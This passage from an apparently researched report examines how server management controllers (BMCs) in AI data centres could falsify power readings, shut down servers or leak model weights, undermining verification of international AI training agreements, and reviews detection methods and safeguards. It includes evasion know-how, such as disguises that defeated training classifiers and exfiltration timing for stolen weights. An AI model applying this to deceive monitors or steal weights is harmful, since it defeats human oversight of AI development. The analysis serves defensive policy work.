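Disconnecting the BMCs altogether is much more expensive. The operator would need staff on site at all hours, or power sockets it can switch remotely. Remote sockets work for ordinary servers, which have their own power cables, but the trays in an NVL72 rack draw power from a shared metal bar. Cutting power at the rack would stop all 72 GPUs, and restarting a single tray would mean pulling that tray out. The BMC also controls the fans in most servers, so an operator usually can't just remove it.

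Disconnecting the controllers from the management network also slows firmware updates. If a technician needed 15 minutes to update each of 2,502 host BMCs by hand, the job would take about 625 hours, or nearly 16 working weeks. With a management network, a script can update a whole rack at once. Without one, the operator would probably update less often and leave known flaws in place for longer, though fewer people could reach them.

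Even with a management network, scheduling updates can be hard. The NSA and CISA recommend checking for BMC updates monthly or quarterly and installing them during planned downtime. Guo and colleagues point out that long computing jobs may run past an organisation's patching deadline. A training run can last for months, and some updates interrupt the host. The operator could pause training at a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's progress), or update a few spare servers at a time and swap them in.

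For most operators, the best compromise is a physically separate management network with a well-protected gateway, no internet route, and as little host-to-BMC access as their maintenance tools allow. This setup keeps the BMC's useful functions and blocks access by most outsiders.

The table below covers the harder case, in which a state distrusts the firmware itself and the BMC is assumed to be running malicious code already. None of the barriers stops that code from switching off the server or falsifying its readings.

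| Barrier | Reflash the host | Read host memory | Switch off the server | Falsify readings | Send data out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate network, no internet route | No effect | No effect | Blocks outside orders, but not a timer | No effect | Blocks it, if the shared port is also unusable |
| One-way sensor link | No effect | No effect | Blocks outside orders, but not a timer | No effect | Leaves a narrow path in the readings |
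| In-band channel disabled | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops the host from using this channel to alter the BMC | No effect |
| IOMMU restricting the BMC | No effect | Blocks DMA while the setting holds | No effect | No effect | Leaves less to send |
| Write-protected host flash | Protects code, but not settings | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Encrypted memory | No effect | Yields only encrypted data, barring a flaw | No effect | No effect | Leaves less to send |

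## How could the controller undermine monitoring of AI training?

Network and host barriers keep most outsiders away from a BMC, but malicious firmware inside it can still report false readings or switch off the server. Either could damage an agreement on AI training. The extent of the damage depends on what evidence the verifier uses and who controls the firmware.

### What a verifier would rely on

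An agreement might limit the size of training runs, or ban large ones and allow only inference (running a finished model to answer requests). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into checking that the operator's declared work took place and followed the rules, and checking that the operator's chips did no undeclared work. The paper considers only activity on thousands of advanced AI chips over several months, partly because smaller jobs could fall within a sensor's margin of error.

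They propose six layers of evidence. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The technical layers are:

- AI chips that record what they run, protected by secure boot and confidential computing
- network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters

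A BMC poses the greatest risk to unsigned telemetry, because a GPU's readings often pass through the server's management controllers, which could alter them before anyone outside receives them. If the chip signs its records, the BMC can still withhold them, as with attestation, but can't alter them undetected. Taps and power meters can bypass the BMC.

Proposals for AI agreements rarely go into this much detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and sorts their measures by purpose: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. BMCs mainly affect the monitoring of known facilities. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors at these facilities, and four include measurements from outside the chips. None of the categories covers server management firmware, and firmware of any kind appears only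 under "offline licensing", a scheme for authorising what chips may do.

Other work discusses the supply chain in general terms. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for security features in AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that well-resourced states will try to cheat, and doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to resist them. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights covers deliberate back doors in products and stolen firmware signing keys. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked priorities in *AI Security Priorities* with the help of more than 20 leaders and experts. Their top ten include confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for storing weights, but not BMCs.

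A government that wants to know how BMCs would affect an agreement therefore has to combine these proposals with the separate research on BMC security.

### Two different adversaries

| | Operator deceiving the verifier | Maker, or its government, acting against the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely aim | Hide prohibited training | Steal secrets, disrupt work, or make an honest operator look guilty |
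| Starting position | Physical access and administrator rights | The signing key, or a flaw that others don't know about |
| What is exposed | Power and temperature readings, firmware versions, restart logs | Model weights, training methods, encryption keys, working time |
| Most useful defence | Measurements that bypass the server | Blocked network routes, encrypted memory, firmware review |

#### The operator

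An operator that wants to hide training can change the BMC's firmware so that busy servers appear idle. If the operator can't get past the firmware signature check, it may still be able to tamper with the board or put another device between the BMC and the verifier.

The operator could also stop sending readings and blame a fault. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear agreements do. Applying that rule to every missing reading would punish honest operators for the hardware failures that large clusters have every day. The parties would need to agree how long a gap in readings can last and when it entitles the verifier to inspect the server.

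#### The maker or its government

An operator that follows the rules worries instead that the maker could use the BMC to switch off servers during a political dispute, or lower their power limits so that training takes longer. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches for AI chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action by a device that can both monitor and restrict chips. BMC firmware could already give one maker a kill switch that needs no such approval.

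The maker's government may be able to break into a BMC without the company's help. According to RAND, China requires its security researchers to tell the state about new flaws before they tell the affected company. The United States has its own process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence use. Either government might therefore know how to exploit a BMC flaw before the maker can fix it.

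Without reading any weights, a BMC could reveal when a cluster is training and for how long, through its power and temperature readings. A rival state might want to know this even if the operator is keeping to the agreement. That state might also use the BMC to report false readings that make an honest operator look suspicious. Independent meters would then protect the operator against a false accusation.

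The verifier is worst off when the maker and operator work together. The maker could sign firmware that misreports power draw, and it would pass both the signature check and any attestation based on the maker's list of approved firmware. The verifier could detect the false readings only by reviewing the firmware or measuring the server some other way.

### How well can readings reveal training?

In 2026, researchers built classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, to recognise AI training from a GPU's physical activity.

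#### Readings from inside the GPU

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine measurements that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, recorded once a second. The data cover 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs on nine GPU models from four generations, about 117 GPU-hours in total. The jobs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

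The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Its false-alarm rate was 3.06%. If that rate held in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work, the classifier would wrongly flag about 306 of them as training in any 30-second period. A verifier would have to look for a pattern over time, or reduce false alarms by letting the classifier miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds, producing 20 families of disguised jobs. To simulate an operator using a new trick, they tested the classifier on each family after training it on all the others. Average accuracy was 95.2% on disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. When the designer had studied them, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Large models need many GPUs, and training spread across several GPUs was much easier to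 recognise, with detection rates of at least 99.6%.

All these results assume that the readings are true. Rahman and Tajdari state this assumption and list what a real system would need: a tamper-resistant way to read the GPU's measurements, a signed channel to the verifier, and secure boot for the monitoring software. Like attestation reports, the signed readings would need protection against replay.

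An ordinary BMC doesn't guarantee that its readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari collected their readings through software on the host, whereas a verifier using Redfish would get them from the BMC. The operator may control the software in either case, and if that software reports false readings, improving the classifier won't help.

#### A probe on the GPU's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 instead of using the GPU's own readings. The probe, which the verifier would own, measured changes in current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI.

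Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered. They then made 680 recordings with four kinds of disguise, and tested each kind with a classifier developed on the other three. This detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. An additional test raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

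A BMC can't rewrite the probe's measurements, which is the main advantage over telemetry. But inspectors need physical access to install the probe, and probably a continuing presence to protect it. A 10,000-GPU cluster would need 10,000 probes, which would produce 200 GB per second at two bytes per measurement. The classifier worked almost as well with one measurement in 256, which would reduce this to about 0.8 GB per second. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU, so they don't show whether the method works equally well on other GPU models.

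#### Checking against the declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that learns only what the current looks like during permitted work and raises an alarm when it looks different, so the verifier doesn't have to predict every way of disguising forbidden work.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 GPU. The declared work consisted of inference with a small language model and idle periods. The test recordings included 188 usable episodes of training hidden within inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

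The monitor's weak point is the reference recording, from which it learns what is normal. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of later idle time. That failure would be annoying but obvious. When the recording contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training and still stay quiet during permitted work, so nobody would notice the failure.

Inspectors would therefore have to control what the server runs during the reference recording, and they couldn't rely on the BMC's account of what is running. Kimpson also recommends recording references on several days, because a monitor using references from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Kimpson further recommends regularly testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training.

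#### A meter for the whole facility

Installing one meter where electricity enters the building would be much easier than putting a probe on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether such a meter could detect training that uses many GPUs (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). During each training step, the GPUs compute together and then exchange results. Power draw rises during computation and falls during the exchange, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle in their model.

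The exact rhythm drifts, so the detector used a method from submarine detection and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a faint signal as its frequency changes. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two measurements a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so a billing meter that reports only hourly totals would not work.

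Only one of the eight kinds of disguise tested defeated the method often. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. A longer test caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In experiments with a small language model, an operator using this kind of disguise needed 93% to 267% more computation to train the model equally well.

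These results come from simulated power data, so they are weaker evidence than measurements at a working data centre would be. The meter also detects only a rhythm, which something other than training may have caused. Some legitimate jobs have a similar rhythm, and so would any smaller training runs the agreement allows. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw to protect the electricity grid can weaken the signal, in which case the verifier may need another meter closer to the chips.

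### An example with false power readings

Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers, and each BMC reports that its server is drawing 4 kW when the true figure is 10 kW. The higher figure is realistic for an eight-GPU server, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-sized GPUs draw about 10 MW.

The BMCs report a total of 4 MW (1,000 × 4 kW), but an outside meter shows 10 MW. The 6 MW gap is far too large to be measurement error. The comparison assumes that the meter is accurate, that the operator can't tamper with it, and that it measures only these servers. If it also measures cooling and losses in the power equipment, the verifier has to allow for those. A 30% allowance would raise the expected total to 5.2 MW, only about half of what the meter shows.

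Falsifying fewer readings would be harder to detect. If only 50 of the servers falsely reported 4 kW and the others reported accurately, the gap would be 0.3 MW, or 3% of the total, which uncertainty about cooling could easily hide. Meters on individual racks would help. In a rack with four of the misreporting servers, the BMCs would report 16 kW and the meter would show 40 kW.

An operator could also report its power draw truthfully and lie about what the servers are computing. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the question is how much extra computation a verifier can rule out from power draw alone. They divide the energy a machine uses into three parts:

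*E* = *r*<sub>d</sub>*C*<sub>d</sub> + *r*<sub>h</sub>*C*<sub>h</sub> + *E*<sub>0</sub>

Here *C*<sub>d</sub> is the number of declared operations and *C*<sub>h</sub> is the number of hidden ones. The two *r* terms are the average energy per operation, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is overhead such as idle power. The meter measures only the total, *E*. The verifier knows *C*<sub>d</sub> from the declaration but doesn't know either *r* term exactly.

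On an NVIDIA A100, the same type of 16-bit calculation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending largely on the numbers the chip was multiplying. One honest job could therefore use about twice as much energy as another of the same size. The verifier has to allow for the higher energy use, which leaves room for hidden work when the declared job uses less.

In the worst case, power measurements couldn't rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs some types of operation faster than others. It is a cautious upper limit that a real operator might not be able to reach, but a schedule constructed for the study hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% in the study's most restrictive case, in which the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions.

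A power meter is very good for detecting a BMC that reports 4 kW when the server is drawing 10 kW, but much worse for estimating how much computation took place when the reported power is correct.

### An example with stolen weights

The operator's greatest fear may be that the maker will copy its model. Suppose the weights occupy one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which is enough for 500 billion parameters at two bytes each. The time needed to send them depends on the connection:

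| Speed | A connection that might have this speed | Time to send 1 TB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Gbit/s | The BMC's management port at full speed | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | A gateway that limits outgoing traffic | 9 days |
| 1 kbit/s | Data hidden in sensor readings | 254 years |

The biggest assumption is that the BMC can reach the weights at all, which no public experiment has shown for weights in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for making weights in GPU memory harder to steal, warns that shared management networks give attackers another way to reach accelerators and their memory. This warning is a reason to isolate these networks, but it doesn't show that weights can be stolen through a BMC.

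The calculation also assumes that the connection runs at full speed throughout, that the data can leave the building, and that the thief doesn't compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines the last point. If a thief could shrink the weights to a tenth of their size, the transfer would take about 22 hours instead of 9 days. Reading the data may take longer than sending it, though. At the speed Synacktiv reached on an older HPE controller, reading would take more than 11 days, however fast the management port was.

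If the 18 host BMCs in a GB300 rack each sent a different part of the model at 1 Gbit/s, the whole transfer would take about seven and a half minutes. The operator should therefore limit the total traffic leaving the management network, as well as the speed of each port.

A slow connection makes large files hard to steal, but small secrets can still leak quickly. At 1 kbit/s, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second to send. In a day, the same connection can carry 10.8 MB, which is enough for a lot of source code or a detailed description of how the operator trains its models. A maker that already had an encrypted copy of the weights might need only the key to read them.

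The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no theft of model weights, by any route, had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

### Would the proposed safeguards solve the problem?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware monitoring as feasible in principle but unevenly developed. The description also fits the measures that could reduce reliance on BMCs.

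#### Outside sensors

Outside sensors are the best defence against a BMC that reports false readings, and the parties could add them to existing data centres. The 10,000-GPU cluster described earlier would need 139 meters at one per rack, compared with 10,008 probes at one per GPU.

The sensors can create a new spying risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover AI models' structure and weights, and even users' text. An operator would have good reason to object if a rival state recorded the current in every GPU millions of times a second. A facility meter that takes a few measurements a second should reveal much less. A device inside the data centre could analyse the faster probes' recordings and send out only the result, but both sides would have to inspect that device.

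The meter also needs its own electronics and firmware. If its readings travelled to the verifier through the server's BMC, the original problem would return, so the meter should sign them and send them over a separate connection. A maker could still switch off a server, and the meter could only help establish when the power fell.

#### Separate verification devices

Some researchers propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. In the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design, this processor could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. If someone opened the enclosure, the device could destroy the chip.

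Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then add it to existing chips. But in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari still treated building suitable hardware as an open problem. Such a device could provide much better evidence than a BMC, but it would sit inside a server whose power the BMC controls. It should therefore have a backup power source or at least record every interruption, and it should verify any firmware updates from the BMC before accepting them.

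A simpler device could limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a big training run. If this limit were only a setting in a network switch, someone who controlled the switch's BMC might be able to change it. A physically slow link would be safer because new firmware couldn't make it faster.

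#### Jointly trusted data centres

A verifier can also re-run a random sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration was probably accurate for that sample. This addresses the main weakness of power meters, which can't show what a chip was computing.

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Its servers would have BMCs too, and the operator would have to bring its weights and training data to the facility. But the facility could be fairly small. Repeating 1% of a 10,000-GPU cluster's work at the same speed would take 100 GPUs, or 13 eight-GPU servers. With one host BMC and one HMC in each server, inspectors would have 26 controllers to examine instead of the cluster's 2,500.

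Extreme precautions are also more practical at that size. The parties could disconnect the whole facility from outside networks, keep staff on site to restart servers by hand, and destroy the storage afterwards. A BMC that copied the weights would then have nowhere to send them. It might still change the results, so each state could repeat some jobs on servers from a different maker to check them.

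#### Inspectors and the power switch

Many of these technologies aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often take their place, and inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras. They could also copy firmware directly from a sample of BMCs instead of relying on the version number the BMCs report.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest powering off any hardware that the verifier can't adequately monitor, then continuously checking that it stays off. BMCs complicate this because they can turn a host back on. The parties should cut the mains supply to the rack, or at least meter it. A running AI server draws several kilowatts, so a meter would quickly show if one had started again.

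### Are back doors in the AI chips a bigger worry?

One objection is that BMCs are a distraction. A GPU handles the weights directly, so a back door in the GPU could copy them or interfere with training without first getting through the host. The back door might also produce a valid signature on a false report. If a state distrusts the company that designed its GPUs, securing the BMC won't remove the risk of a GPU back door.

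The objection is strongest for a rack such as the GB300 NVL72, where NVIDIA supplies both the GPUs and most of the management firmware. Replacing only the host BMC would do little for an operator that distrusts NVIDIA. The objection is weaker when another company builds the server and signs the BMC firmware, because the operator must also trust that company and its government.

BMCs are also a more practical target for many attackers than the silicon of a GPU, because putting a back door in the silicon would require access to the chip's design or manufacture, which few attackers have. Criminals and unidentified groups have already exploited BMCs, and researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in them. NVIDIA's security team warned that a compromised BMC could give an attacker lasting and hard-to-detect access to a whole fleet of machines.

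An operator trying to deceive a verifier probably can't redesign an NVIDIA GPU, but it may be able to replace the firmware on a BMC in its own building. If the verifier relies on readings from that BMC, the operator doesn't need a back door in the GPU.

Back doors in accelerators probably deserve more attention than the BMC when protecting model weights, since BMC access to GPU memory remains unproven. The BMC is at least as important when guarding against false readings and sudden shutdowns. Some safeguards help against both. An outside power meter doesn't rely on readings from either chip, and an isolated network makes it harder for a compromised GPU or BMC to send out copied data.
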